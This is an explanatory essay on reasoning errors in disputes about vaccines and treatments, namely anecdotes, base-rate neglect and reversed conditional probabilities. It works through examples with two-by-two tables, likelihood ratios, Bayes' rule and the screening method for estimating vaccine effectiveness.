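# Single cases, base rates and reversed probabilities in disputes about vaccines and treatments

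## What is being claimed when people say a treatment works or is safe

Arguments about whether a vaccine or treatment works, or is safe, are mostly about how often something happens. But people tend to argue from one relative's illness, one remarkable recovery, or the share of hospital patients who had taken the vaccine, which leads to some common errors. One is drawing a general conclusion from an anecdote, a report of what happened to one person or a few. Another is base-rate neglect, which means interpreting a figure without asking how many people had the treatment. A third, the reversed conditional, is confusing the chance that a patient had the vaccine with the chance that a vaccinated person becomes a patient. Anyone can make these errors, including officials, scientists and enthusiasts for a treatment.

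In an invented conversation over dinner, Martin says that the flu vaccine does not work, because his uncle was vaccinated in October and still spent a week of January in bed with flu. Leila answers that it does work, because vaccinated people in a trial caught flu 60% less often than people who received a placebo, an inactive injection. Martin insists that his uncle really was ill, and Leila replies that the trial was large.

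Leila and Martin may both have their facts right. If 10 in every 100 people in the placebo group caught flu, a 60% reduction means that 4 in every 100 vaccinated people still caught it, so Leila's own trial included people like Martin's uncle. His uncle's case would refute the claim that the vaccine protects everyone, and her figure would count against the claim that vaccinated people catch flu as often as anyone else. Both use the word "works" without saying which claim they mean.

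### Kinds of claim

A universal claim covers every member of a group, such as "nobody who has had two doses of measles vaccine catches measles", so one exception refutes it. Specialists seldom make such claims on purpose, but when an official announces that a vaccine "stops" a disease or is "completely safe", listeners may fairly take the claim as universal. The World Health Organization avoids such a claim in *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019), its manual for judging illnesses that follow vaccination, which states plainly that vaccines are not 100% safe.

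A statistical claim is about how often something happens in a group, and it allows exceptions. An example is "children who have had the chickenpox vaccine catch chickenpox less often than children who have not". A complete version names the outcome, the period, the population and the comparison. *Vaccine Efficacy Estimands Implied by Common Estimators* (Fay, Follmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests including the country, the year and the length of follow-up when describing a particular trial. For a vaccine with 70% efficacy, one might say, for example, that among people living in the United States in 2020, vaccination caused a 70% reduction in the average chance of catching the disease by a given date. A speaker who leaves out the place and the dates is assuming, usually without noticing, that the figure applies to other people and other seasons.

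"The flu vaccine works" is a third kind of claim, a generic, which is a general statement without a quantity, like "vaccines prevent disease" or "antibiotics cause diarrhoea". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that a generic does not answer the question "how many?". People accept "ticks carry Lyme disease" although only about one tick in a hundred does. Martin and Leila could therefore contradict each other all evening without either committing to a number.

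Statements about causes can also be read in several ways. *Adverse Events Associated with Childhood Vaccines* (1994), a review of vaccine harms by a US advisory body, the Institute of Medicine, gives the example "Vaccine x causes Guillain-Barré syndrome" (a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves). This could mean that everyone who has the vaccine develops the syndrome, that every case of the syndrome comes from the vaccine, or that the vaccine has caused or will cause the syndrome in at least one person. For most causes of disease, only the last and weakest reading is true. Smoking causes coronary heart disease, yet many smokers never develop it and some people with none of the known risk factors do.

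The weakest reading is that an effect can happen. For example, measles vaccine can cause thrombocytopenia, a shortage of the blood cells that stop bleeding. One true case is enough to establish such a claim, but the claim implies nothing about how often the effect happens.

Saying that a vaccine harmed a particular person, as in "this boy's low platelet count came from his measles vaccine", is different from saying that it can cause that harm. The vaccine can lower platelet counts, but a recent infection or another illness may have lowered this boy's, and WHO warns its assessors that a straightforward answer for one person is seldom possible. A causal claim also goes beyond the order of events. Someone who says "the tablets cured my cold", rather than "I took the tablets and my cold cleared up", is making a claim about what would have happened without the tablets, which nobody observed.

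The 1994 Institute of Medicine committee called these questions "Can it?", "Did it?" and "Will it?". The last is about how often the vaccine will cause the harm in people who receive it, and it matters most to a parent deciding whether to vaccinate a child. To answer it, researchers need to know how much more often the harm occurs in vaccinated people than in otherwise similar unvaccinated people. The committee noted that they cannot give a numerical answer when the only evidence that a vaccine can cause a harm comes from case reports.

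"Safe" is, if anything, a looser word than "works". A speaker may mean that the vaccine harms nobody, that serious harm is rare, or that the harm is small enough to accept given the benefit. If an official means that the benefit justifies the harm, but a parent hears that nobody will be harmed, they will disagree over the first confirmed injury, even though the official already expected some injuries.

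### The two-by-two table

Testing a statistical claim takes four counts. CDC's *Measures of Risk*, a textbook lesson from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, arranges them in a two-by-two table. One of its examples is an outbreak of chickenpox among schoolchildren in nine Oregon classrooms in 2002:

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 18 | 134 | 152 |
| Unvaccinated | 3 | 4 | 7 |
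| Total | 21 | 138 | 159 |

The risk in a group is the number of people who fell ill divided by the total number of people in the group. That total is the denominator, shown at the end of each row. The risk was 18/152, or 11.8%, among the vaccinated children and 3/7, or 42.9%, among the unvaccinated. Each of these is an absolute risk, meaning the probability that a child in that group caught chickenpox during the outbreak.

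The relative risk is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group:

relative risk = 11.8 / 42.9 = 0.28

Vaccinated children were thus a little over a quarter as likely to fall ill. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference, and a figure above 1 would mean that the vaccinated children fared worse. Efficacy is one minus the relative risk:

efficacy = 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, or 72%

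Epidemiologists use "efficacy" for results from trials and "effectiveness" for the same measure in ordinary use, so the Oregon figure is a measure of effectiveness. It is the proportion of expected cases that did not occur. If the 152 vaccinated children had fallen ill at the same rate as the unvaccinated children, about 65 would have caught chickenpox; 18 did, which is 72% fewer. The share of vaccinated children who stayed well is a different figure, 88%.

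The example is good for learning the arithmetic but rather poor evidence about the vaccine, because there were only seven unvaccinated children. If two of them had fallen ill instead of three, the calculated effectiveness would have been about 59%, and if four had, about 79%.

Relative and absolute figures can give very different impressions of the same result. In Oregon the absolute difference was large, 31 percentage points, because chickenpox was spreading in the classrooms. In a general population, most people may escape a disease over a few months whether or not they are vaccinated, so the absolute difference can be small. The American Pharmacists Association's *Using Numbers to Communicate COVID-19 Risk to Patients* contrasts "95% fewer infections" with an infection rate that "fell by 0.84%", and advises pharmacists to give both kinds of figure. Both are correct if about 88 in every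 10,000 unvaccinated people and about 4 in every 10,000 vaccinated people caught the infection. An advocate will be tempted to quote only the relative figure and a critic only the absolute one. The relative figure leaves out how likely infection was to begin with, and the absolute figure depends heavily on how long the researchers counted infections and how much virus was circulating.

Defenders of a treatment are tempted to quote the relative change in risk for its benefits but the absolute change for its harms. If a vaccine raised the risk of a rare disorder from 1 in a million to 5 in a million, a critic could truthfully report a fivefold increase, and a defender could truthfully report four extra cases per million people.

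An efficacy figure also does not show how the protection is spread among people. Fay and colleagues describe two extremes. An "all-or-none" vaccine with an efficacy of 70% protects 70% of people completely and does nothing for the rest. A "leaky" one lowers everybody's risk at each moment by 70%. When few people in a trial fall ill, the usual ways of calculating efficacy give nearly the same answer, so the headline figure alone does not show which kind of vaccine was tested. The vaccine might have failed altogether in Martin's uncle, or it might have partly protected him and he was unlucky. The trial measured an average effect across a population, because researchers see each participant either with the vaccine or without it, never both.

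A single story adds one person to one cell. The uncle belongs under "vaccinated, ill". A patient who took a remedy and recovered belongs under "treated, well", and supporters of a remedy can collect hundreds of such patients without learning anything about the other three cells. Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris teach general readers to check all four cells, using what they call a possibility grid. Their example, which the economics blog Conversable Economist retells, is a man who recommended Amazon and Tesla shares years before the prices soared. To judge his skill, we also need to know which of his recommendations did badly and which winners he missed. For a remedy, the missing counts are the people who took it and stayed ill, the people who recovered without it, and the people who stayed ill without it.

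### Where the counts come from

Even a full table can mislead if the two rows contain different sorts of people. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to the treatment or the comparison group by chance, so at the start the groups differ in age, health and habits only by luck. In an observational study, they count what happens to people who decided for themselves whether to take the treatment. If older people are more likely to take a vaccine and also more likely to die, the vaccine will look worse than it is. This is confounding, and it can also make a treatment look better than it is, for instance when healthier people are more likely to choose it. The Oregon figures are observational. In a case report, a clinician describes one patient, with no comparison group.

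*Adverse Effects of Vaccines* (Institute of Medicine, 2012) follows the usual ranking of evidence, with trials above observational studies and studies with a comparison group above those without one. This ranking is less useful for rare harms, because trials almost always enrol too few people to detect them. If a vaccine harms 1 in every 100,000 people who have it, there is a more than 80% chance that a trial with 20,000 vaccinated participants will include no such case. The report therefore treats studies with no cases of a given harm as uninformative about that harm. An official who says "there were no cases in the trial, so the vaccine does not cause it" is also making an error about denominators.

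Researchers running vaccine trials usually leave out of the main result anyone who falls ill before the vaccine has had time to take full effect. In stories like Martin's, a relative who catches flu four days after the injection is therefore not a counterexample to the published efficacy. A sceptic can still fairly ask what happened in those first days, and Fay and colleagues add that the exclusion complicates the comparison, since the people who remain in the two groups may no longer be alike.

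### When an argument is a fallacy

Most scholars of fallacies use the word only for arguments, though in everyday speech it often means a popular false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* offers a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is. Two standard types apply to everyday disputes about vaccines and treatments. Equivocation is using one word in two senses within an argument, as when someone shows that a vaccine does not "work" for everybody and concludes that it does not "work". The fallacy of irrelevant conclusion is giving a good argument for something that was not in dispute. In the encyclopedia's example, proving that Calgary is not Canada's biggest city does not refute the claim that it is the fastest-growing.

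Martin's argument is a fallacy if he means that the vaccine makes no difference, because some vaccinated people will fall ill even if it prevents 60% of cases. Leila would also commit a fallacy if she cited the trial as proof that his uncle cannot have had flu.

A fallacious argument can still have a true conclusion. Someone who says "I had the chickenpox vaccine and never caught chickenpox, so it works" is right that the vaccine works but has given almost no reason to think so. Showing that this argument is weak does not show that the vaccine is useless. Similarly, Leila can find the flaw in Martin's reasoning, but she needs the trial to show that the vaccine is effective.

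### Possible reasons why the numbers are missing

Martin could have asked how many vaccinated and how many unvaccinated people caught flu that winter. People may not ask this for several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same person. Different reasons call for different remedies. A clearer table should help someone who struggles with percentages, but do little for someone who thinks the health agency made up the figures.

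- Lack of skill: people cannot do the arithmetic, even with all the figures in front of them.
- Unhelpful number formats: people could do the arithmetic with counts, but officials and journalists give them percentages and ratios.
- Memory for stories: one patient's story comes to mind more easily than a rate does.
- Prior commitment: people who have already taken a side examine figures closely only when they dislike them.
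- Wording: speakers use generics, so their listeners never meet a quantity to reason about.
- Distrust: people understand the figures and reject them because they doubt whoever produced them.

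## What a single case can prove or refute

Suppose Martin's uncle had the flu vaccine in October and caught flu in January. If Leila had claimed that nobody who has the vaccine catches flu, this one case would refute her claim, without any figures or comparison group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates the logic with swans. Seeing any number of white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white, but seeing a single black one disproves it.

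Leila could still ask whether a laboratory confirmed that the uncle had flu, since other viruses cause similar symptoms. She might also look for a reason why the vaccine failed in his case. The philosopher Karl Popper accepted explanations of this kind when they led to new predictions that could fail. For example, when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws implied, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and found Neptune in 1846. "The clinic's fridge had broken down" also leads to a new prediction, since the clinic's other patients should then have caught flu unusually often too. "His body can't have responded properly" is a poor explanation if Leila says it of every vaccinated person who falls ill and has no other evidence for it.

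By contrast, a single case can prove a claim that something can happen. One true case establishes that a vaccine can cause a severe allergic reaction, provided that the vaccine caused the reaction and did not merely come before it. Clinicians have special methods for judging this. No number of healthy vaccinated people can refute the claim, but a large study can limit how often the harm happens. If a vaccine caused an otherwise unknown disorder in 1 in every 100,000 people, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding no cases among 300,000 vaccinated people. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the disorder is rarer than that. A critic who replies "you can't prove it never happens" is correct, but the same objection applies to everyday substances such as tap water.

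### Why statistical claims survive exceptions

Popper is best known for the view that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that observations could show it to be false. But he argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) that a counterexample cannot refute a claim about probability in this way. Suppose we estimate that a coin lands heads half the time, and it then lands heads on every toss. In practice we would drop the estimate, but the tosses do not logically contradict it, because a fair coin has some chance, however small, of producing any run of heads we could observe. The estimate even implies that such runs will eventually occur if we keep tossing.

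Popper also pointed out that any probability strictly between 0 and 1 implies that both outcomes will occur. The claim that a treatment works in 87.3% of patients implies that it fails in the other 12.7%, so a patient for whom it failed does not contradict the claim.

Popper recognised that this looked like a fatal problem for his own theory. If no observation can contradict a probability claim, its defenders could blame every bad result on bad luck. He therefore proposed a methodological rule that scientists should never attribute a reproducible effect to an accumulation of accidents. For example, the molecules of a gas might by chance crowd into one part of their container. A physicist who saw this once could not make it happen again and could not rule out a mistake in the observation. But if physicists could reproduce the deviation, they should reject the probability estimate that made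 it so unlikely. Similarly, someone who claims a success rate of 87.3% can blame luck for a run of failures at one clinic, but should stop doing so if clinic after clinic finds a rate near 50%.

Error Statistics' *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018), a blog post on the philosophy of science, reports that Popper thought astrology was falsifiable but still unscientific, because its followers clung to it after it failed.

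One objection to rejecting probability claims in this way is that improbable things often happen when a hypothesis is true. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, considers the argument "if this theory is true, that probably won't happen; it happened; so the theory is probably false". The argument is invalid, though it resembles a valid one. Drawing the seven of hearts has a probability of 1 in 52, but it does not show that the deck is abnormal. If you toss a fair coin 1,000 times, every possible sequence has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, including the one you get.

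An observation can support a hypothesis under which it was unlikely. Sober borrows an example from the statistician Richard Royall, in which a valet fetches one of two urns, one with 2% white balls and the other with 0.0001%. You draw a white ball. That was unlikely if the valet brought the 2% urn, but 20,000 times less likely if he brought the other, so the white ball is strong evidence that he brought the 2% urn.

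The card example doesn't refute Popper's rule, because drawing a particular card once is not a reproducible effect, as drawing the seven of hearts from a reshuffled deck twenty times running would be. But the urn example shows that the strength of evidence against a claim depends on the alternatives, which his rule leaves out. To decide what a treatment failure shows, we have to compare how probable it would be if the treatment's supporters were right with how probable it would be if its critics were.

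### How much one failure weighs

Sober makes this comparison using the law of likelihood, which says that an observation favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first. Statisticians usually measure how strongly it favours that hypothesis with the likelihood ratio, which is one probability divided by the other. *Popper's Falsification and Corroboration from the Statistical Perspectives*, a 2021 book chapter, proposes likelihood as a measure of what Popper called corroboration, or how well a theory has stood up to tests. Popper insisted that corroboration was not a probability, and the chapter notes that likelihood meets this requirement.

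Suppose a supporter says that a treatment works in 87.3% of patients, and a critic says 50%. Take "works" to mean simply that the patient's symptoms clear within a week, leaving aside how many would have recovered without treatment. Somebody picks one patient at random, and it turns out that the treatment failed. The probability of this was 0.127 if the supporter is right and 0.5 if the critic is:

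likelihood ratio = 0.5 / 0.127 = 3.9

The failure favours the critic by about 4 to 1. A listener who had no other evidence and thought the two claims equally likely should now think there is about an 80% chance that the critic is right. So one randomly chosen case can be useful evidence when people know little else, but it is easily outweighed. Each randomly chosen success favours the supporter by 0.873/0.5, or about 1.7 to 1, so three successes more than cancel out one failure.

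Now suppose there is a trial with 1,000 patients, in which the treatment worked for 873 and failed for 127. To combine independent cases, we multiply their likelihood ratios. In favour of the supporter, this gives:

(0.873 / 0.5)⁸⁷³ × (0.127 / 0.5)¹²⁷ ≈ 5 × 10¹³⁵

That is a number with 136 digits. One more randomly chosen failure divides it by about 4, and it still has 136 digits.

No sensible person would be that confident, because the calculation assumes that the trial was honest and competent. A listener might think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody invented the results and that the true success rate is 50%. That doubt matters far more than the possibility that an honest trial was misled by chance. But one further failure would raise the listener's estimate only to about 4 in 1,000, so it is not much evidence of fraud either.

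If the failed patient was in the trial, her case adds no new evidence, because she is already among the 127. Indiana Public Media gives an everyday example of this mistake. You tell a friend that aspirin relieves pain for 90% of people, and he answers that it doesn't work because it does nothing for his cousin. But the research also included people whom aspirin did not help, which is why the figure is only 90%. Psychologists have run experiments on how people react to a failure that a trial has already counted.

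The weight of a case also depends on which claims are being compared. If the supporter had claimed a 100% success rate, the probability of a failure would have been zero, and one failure would have refuted the claim. If the critic had claimed 85%, the failure would have favoured the critic's claim by only 0.15/0.127, or 1.2 to 1.

The same calculation works for vaccines. In Leila's trial, 10% of the placebo group and 4% of the vaccinated group caught flu. If a randomly chosen vaccinated person caught flu, this favours "the vaccine does nothing" over "the vaccine is 60% effective" by 0.10/0.04, or 2.5 to 1. If the person stayed well, this favours the effective vaccine by only 0.96/0.90, or 1.07 to 1. "I had the jab and I was fine" is therefore even weaker evidence than Martin's story, because most people would have been fine without the vaccine. About fourteen randomly chosen vaccinated people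 who stayed well would balance one who caught flu.

### Stories people tell because they are striking

These ratios apply only to a case chosen without regard to how it turned out. Martin mentioned his uncle because his uncle caught flu. We should therefore ask how likely Martin was to have a story like this to tell.

Return to the treatment that works in either 87.3% or 50% of patients. Suppose a speaker knows several people who have taken it, and will mention a failure if there is one. The more people the speaker can choose from, the less the story is worth:

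| Patients the speaker knows | Chance of at least one failure if it works in 87.3% | Chance if it works in 50% | Likelihood ratio for the 50% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7% | 50% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 49.3% | 96.9% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 74.3% | 99.9% | 1.3 |
| 20 | 93.4% | over 99.9% | 1.07 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |

A television producer who appeals for patients with bad experiences has thousands to choose from, and would find some whichever side was right. Conversable Economist notes that the vaccinated people who fell ill are real and a reporter can interview them on camera, but any one of them may or may not represent the wider statistics. The interview shows that failures exist, which both sides should have expected. Similarly, the remarkable recoveries on a clinic's website show that some patients recover, which both sides should also have expected.

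The economics website Econlib advises readers to "check your base", using the example of someone who thinks of Californians as relaxed and is surprised to meet a serious one. California has 35 million people, so even if Iowans were twice as likely to be serious, a visitor to a national conference would probably meet more serious Californians than serious Iowans. In the same way, a treatment that millions of people take will produce many failures even if it rarely fails.

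A story about a treatment failing is more informative if the speaker also says how many people took the treatment. "I know twenty people who took it, and it failed for only one of them" is evidence for the treatment. Assuming the twenty are a fair sample, one failure among them is about 10,000 times more probable if the treatment works in 87.3% of patients than if it works in 50%.

People's own experience can sometimes correct bad statistics for this reason. Bet On It's *Second Thoughts About Stats vs. Personal Experience* quotes the psychologist Thomas Gilovich on alarming predictions about AIDS in the late 1980s. Oprah Winfrey suggested that a fifth of heterosexuals might die of AIDS by 1990. Gilovich observed that most Americans could not think of anyone who had caught it through heterosexual sex, or anyone who knew such a person, and that this gave them a better idea of the risk. This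 is a stronger argument than Martin's because it uses everyone a person knows, including those to whom nothing happened. It works best against claims that something is common. A harm said to affect 1 person in 100,000 will be missing from nearly everyone's circle of friends whether or not it is real.

### The "person who" argument

Some people answer a statistic by citing someone they know. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross wrote about this as the "man who" argument, and Keith Stanovich as "person who" statistics, after replies that begin "I know a person who...". The blogger Jamie Hale (2011), drawing on a textbook by Stanovich, calls such replies ubiquitous and explains that scientific conclusions are generalisations that hold most of the time but not every time.

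That description fits the aspirin example better than it fits vaccines. "Vaccinated people catch flu less often than unvaccinated people" compares two rates and does not state a rule that most vaccinated people follow. One person does not have a rate, so the uncle is no more an exception to this claim than a rainy day in Madrid is an exception to the claim that Madrid has less rain than London.

People who argue this way can still have some feeling for chance. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) summarise Nisbett and Ross's finding that people often judge others confidently from small or biased samples, but they also describe cases where intuition works well. If a grandparent with nine grandsons and no granddaughters is baffled by this, listeners agree that it needs explaining. The same remark from a grandparent with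 three grandsons sounds odd, because three boys could easily be luck. They report that people are more likely to reason statistically when they can see how the sampling works and what part chance plays. An uncle's illness does not look like a draw from a large group, so Martin may understand the principle well without noticing that it applies.

A single case can refute a universal claim. If an official announces that people who have the vaccine will not catch the disease, "I know a person who did" is a complete refutation, though going on to conclude "so it doesn't work" repeats the fallacy. The official should then give a rate, because if the claim becomes only "no vaccine is perfect", no number of failures could count against it, and Popper would also have objected to that. When the claim is a generic such as "the vaccine prevents flu", it is best to ask how often before anyone offers a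 counterexample. Sceptics who say that a treatment never helps anybody can likewise be refuted by one patient whom it demonstrably helped.

A better defence is that the person in the story may belong to a group for whom the treatment works less well. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 patients in the trial were under 70, and the treatment worked for 828 of them, or 92%. Among the 100 older patients it worked for 45, or 45%. The overall success rate of 87.3% (873 patients) is accurate, but a woman of 80 who relied on it would greatly overestimate her chances. If the treatment failed for her and she suspects that it works less well for people her age, she is right.

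However, the evidence that she is right comes from the 100 older patients. Her own treatment failure would have been unremarkable in either age group. If the trial had enrolled nobody over 70, her case would carry more weight, because there would be no large count of results for people her age. Even then, it would favour a 50% success rate in her age group over an 87.3% rate by at most about 4 to 1, and by less if she came forward because the treatment had failed. Her case would be a good reason to run a trial in older people.

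This defence is also easy to abuse. Every patient is unusual in some way, so after any failure a critic can blame some group the patient belongs to, and a supporter can find a reason not to count the patient. Popper's test for repairs helps again here. "It fails in people over 70" is a claim about other patients, so researchers can check it on people whose results they have not yet seen.

The most philosophical defence is that an average does not settle what will happen to one patient. The 80-year-old belongs to many groups. She may also have diabetes, walk five miles a day and take a drug for high blood pressure. The treatment may work in 45% of people over 70 and 90% of people who walk a lot. The trial may have included nobody like her in every respect. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group's rate to apply to her the reference class problem.

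Even with enough data, philosophers disagree about what a probability means for a single case. Some define a probability as how often something happens in a large group. On that view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we can give the probability of rain on an arbitrarily chosen August day, but for one particular day the probability is just 0 or 1, and we do not know which. Popper disliked this result and argued that probabilities are real tendencies of a physical set-up, so a single event can have one. Another option is to treat the probability as a degree of confidence about the patient. Jonathan Fuller recommends this for medicine, but Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argues that it does not solve the real problem, because a doctor still has to decide which objective facts about the patient should shape the judgement.

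*The Specific Evidence Rule* argues that narrowing the group until it fits the patient exactly defeats its own purpose, because a group with only one member is no longer general and so cannot support a scientific statement. The 80-year-old is the only person who matches her own description completely, and nobody yet knows how she will respond.

A University of Kent blog post describes a more practical way to choose a group. The legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed borrowing Akaike's information criterion, which statisticians use to choose between models. It favours models that fit the data well but penalises each extra quantity that must be estimated. Splitting the invented trial by age passes easily because the two success rates are so far apart. Splitting it by star sign would add eleven rates and probably improve the fit very little. The post raises the possibility that a similar method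 could work in medicine. This would give doctors a consistent way to pick a group, but only using characteristics that somebody recorded.

Some philosophers also doubt that a high rate justifies an unqualified belief about one person. *Moral encroachment and group-to-individual inferences* discusses the "normic" theory, on which evidence justifies a belief only if some special explanation would be needed were the belief false. A shop staying shut past the opening time on its sign would need such an explanation, but a fair ten-sided die landing on 10 would not, although the chance was only 10%. On this theory, a doctor who knows only the 87.3% figure is justified in believing that the treatment will probably work for a patient, but not that it will work.

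The patient who says "your average can't tell me what will happen to me" is right, but she still has to decide whether to take the treatment, and the success rates among treated and untreated people of about her age are relevant to that decision. A group of 100 people over 70 is an imperfect guide to her, but a neighbour for whom the treatment failed is a worse one. If she relies on his story, she is still judging her chances from a reference class, but one with only a single member.

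## Reversed probabilities and missing base rates

Martin might stop using his uncle as an example and bring a statistic to the next dinner. He says that nearly half the local hospital's patients with a certain infection had been vaccinated against it, and concludes that the vaccine makes no difference. Nobody can accuse him of picking out a striking case, because he has counted every patient.

Suppose his town has 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 have had the vaccine. Over the winter, 1% of the unvaccinated people go into hospital with the infection. The vaccine is 90% effective at preventing this, so the risk for vaccinated people is 0.1%. That gives these counts:

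| | In hospital | Not in hospital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 9 | 8,991 | 9,000 |
| Unvaccinated | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Total | 19 | 9,981 | 10,000 |

Martin's figure comes from the first column: 9 of the 19 patients had had the vaccine, or 47%. Someone deciding whether to have it needs the rows, which give a risk of 9 in 9,000 with the vaccine and 10 in 1,000 without it. Both 47% and 0.1% are conditional probabilities. The notation P(A | B) means the probability of A among those cases where B holds:

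P(vaccinated | in hospital) = 9/19 = 47%

P(in hospital | vaccinated) = 9/9,000 = 0.1%

Both fractions have the same nine people in the numerator, but the first divides them by all the patients and the second by all the vaccinated people. Mistaking one of these probabilities for the other is called the error of the reversed conditional. The difference is obvious with familiar groups. Hardly anyone concludes that most tall people are professional basketball players because most professional basketball players are tall.

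### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule converts one conditional probability into the other. It comes from counting the vaccinated patients in two ways. We can start with the patients and take the share who had the vaccine, or start with the vaccinated people and take the share who became patients. With V for vaccinated and H for in hospital:

P(V | H) × P(H) = P(H | V) × P(V)

Dividing both sides by P(H) gives the rule:

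P(V | H) = P(H | V) × P(V) / P(H)

In Martin's town this is 0.001 × 0.9 / 0.0019, which is again 47%. P(V) is the base rate of vaccination, which health officials call coverage.

The same rule holds for unvaccinated people, U. If we divide the equation for V by the equation for U, P(H) cancels out:

P(V | H) / P(U | H) = [P(H | V) / P(H | U)] × [P(V) / P(U)]

The ratio on the left is the odds of vaccination among patients, meaning the number of vaccinated patients for each unvaccinated one. The last ratio is the odds of vaccination in the whole population, and the one in the middle is the relative risk. In words:

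odds of vaccination among patients = relative risk × odds of vaccination in the population

The town has nine vaccinated people for every unvaccinated person, and the relative risk for vaccinated people is 0.1. The odds that a patient is vaccinated are therefore 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, or nine vaccinated patients for every ten unvaccinated ones.

The vaccinated share of patients thus depends on coverage as well as on the vaccine. The next table keeps the same vaccine and the same 1% risk for unvaccinated people, but changes the coverage in a city of 100,000:

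| Coverage | Vaccinated patients | Unvaccinated patients | All patients | Vaccinated share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 500 | 550 | 9% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 190 | 47% |
| 95% | 95 | 50 | 145 | 66% |
| 99% | 99 | 10 | 109 | 91% |

The vaccine is equally effective in every row. As coverage rises, the vaccinated share of patients grows tenfold while the total number of patients falls by four-fifths. Vaccinating everybody instead of nobody would cut the number of patients from 1,000 to 100, all of them vaccinated.

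### Working backwards to effectiveness

We can also turn the formula round and estimate how well a vaccine works from the patients:

effectiveness = 1 − (odds of vaccination among patients / odds of vaccination in the population)

For Martin's town this is 1 − 0.9/9, or 90%. Epidemiologists call this the screening method. In *Estimation of vaccine effectiveness using the screening method*, Flannery, Andrews and colleagues explain that Orenstein and colleagues proposed it in 1985 as a quick check during measles outbreaks, to show whether a vaccine was performing as expected or needed further investigation. C. P. Farrington popularised it in a 1993 paper with the same title, which also covers how to calculate margins of error. The method takes little work because nobody has to trace the people who stayed well. It needs only the vaccinated share of the patients and the vaccinated share of the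 population they came from.

In the Oregon chickenpox outbreak, 18 of the children who fell ill were vaccinated and 3 were unvaccinated. The classrooms as a whole had 152 vaccinated and 7 unvaccinated children. Dividing 18/3 by 152/7 gives 0.28, the same relative risk as the direct calculation. The two results match exactly because the formula compares the ill children with all the children. Comparing them only with those who stayed well would give 0.18 and make the vaccine look better than it was. The difference is negligible when few people fall ill.

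Without the coverage figure, Martin's "9 of 19" is compatible with almost any conclusion. If 99% of the town had been vaccinated, it would mean that the vaccine prevented 99% of hospital admissions, and at 75% coverage, 70% of them. At 47% coverage, the vaccine would have made no difference, and at 30%, vaccinated people would have had about twice the risk of unvaccinated people. Vaccinated people had the lower risk if they make up a smaller share of patients than of the population.

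Supporters of a vaccine can make Martin's mistake too. Suppose an official announces, a few weeks into a vaccination campaign, that 95% of patients are unvaccinated. If only 5% of the population has been vaccinated so far, we would expect that figure even if the vaccine had no effect.

### How far to trust the estimate

Vaccination coverage must be measured among the people who could have become patients. In *COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness estimation using the screening method* (2022), WHO recommends excluding partly vaccinated people when calculating the vaccinated share of both the patients and the population, and using coverage from the time the patients fell ill. It advises against using the method early in a campaign, when coverage is changing quickly.

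Small errors matter most when nearly everyone has had the vaccine. In the 99% row of the table, an investigator who believed that coverage was 95% would calculate an effectiveness of 48% instead of 90%. Cohen, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment of the Screening Method to Evaluate Vaccine Effectiveness*, applied the formula to a vaccine against seven types of pneumococcus, a bacterium that can infect the blood. In 2009, about 97% of young children in the American areas they studied had received at least one dose, as had 99 of the 100 children with invasive disease. The formula gave an effectiveness of −240%, as if the vaccine had more than tripled the risk. If four of the 100 children had been unvaccinated instead of one, the estimate would have been nearly +20%.

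By 2009 the seven types in the vaccine had almost vanished, and they caused only one of those 100 cases. The vaccine therefore had little left to prevent, and chance outweighed whatever effect remained. When Cohen and colleagues counted only disease from the seven types, the yearly estimates ranged from 62% to 97% in the years for which they could calculate one.

The method did better in Hungary. In *Real-Time Monitoring of the Effectiveness of Six COVID-19 Vaccines*, Horváth, Ferenci and colleagues (2022) applied it separately to each age group and vaccine brand, and only after coverage had stopped rising steeply. Their results were similar to those of studies that had followed vaccinated and unvaccinated Hungarians directly. The agreement is reassuring, but all these studies relied on similar surveillance records, so faults in those records could have affected them all.

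Even correct counts can mislead if vaccinated people differ from others or are tested more. *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness* (Perumal, Schönfeld and Wichmann, 2024) found that vaccinated people in Germany kept testing themselves more often than unvaccinated people after compulsory testing ended. Testing therefore picked up more of their mild infections, and the vaccines seemed to get sharply worse at preventing mild illness. Hospitals also tested everyone they admitted, so a patient with a broken leg and a mild infection could count as a COVID-19 admission. If a vaccine prevents severe illness but not mild infection, counting such patients moves the vaccinated share of "cases" closer to the vaccinated share of the population and makes the vaccine look weaker. Perumal and colleagues recommend treating the results only as rough guidance.

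### Three errors that are easy to confuse

Someone who reverses the conditional says, "47% of the patients had had the vaccine, so if I have it I've got a 47% chance of ending up in hospital." The 47% is correct as the share of patients who were vaccinated, but to find the chance of hospitalisation after vaccination, the speaker would need to divide the number of vaccinated patients by the number of vaccinated people.

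Martin's error is base-rate neglect. He understands that 47% is the share of patients who were vaccinated, not anybody's risk. But he draws a conclusion about the vaccine without asking what share of the town was vaccinated. He reasons as though half the town was. If 5,000 people were vaccinated and 5,000 were not, nine vaccinated and ten unvaccinated patients would mean that the vaccine did almost nothing.

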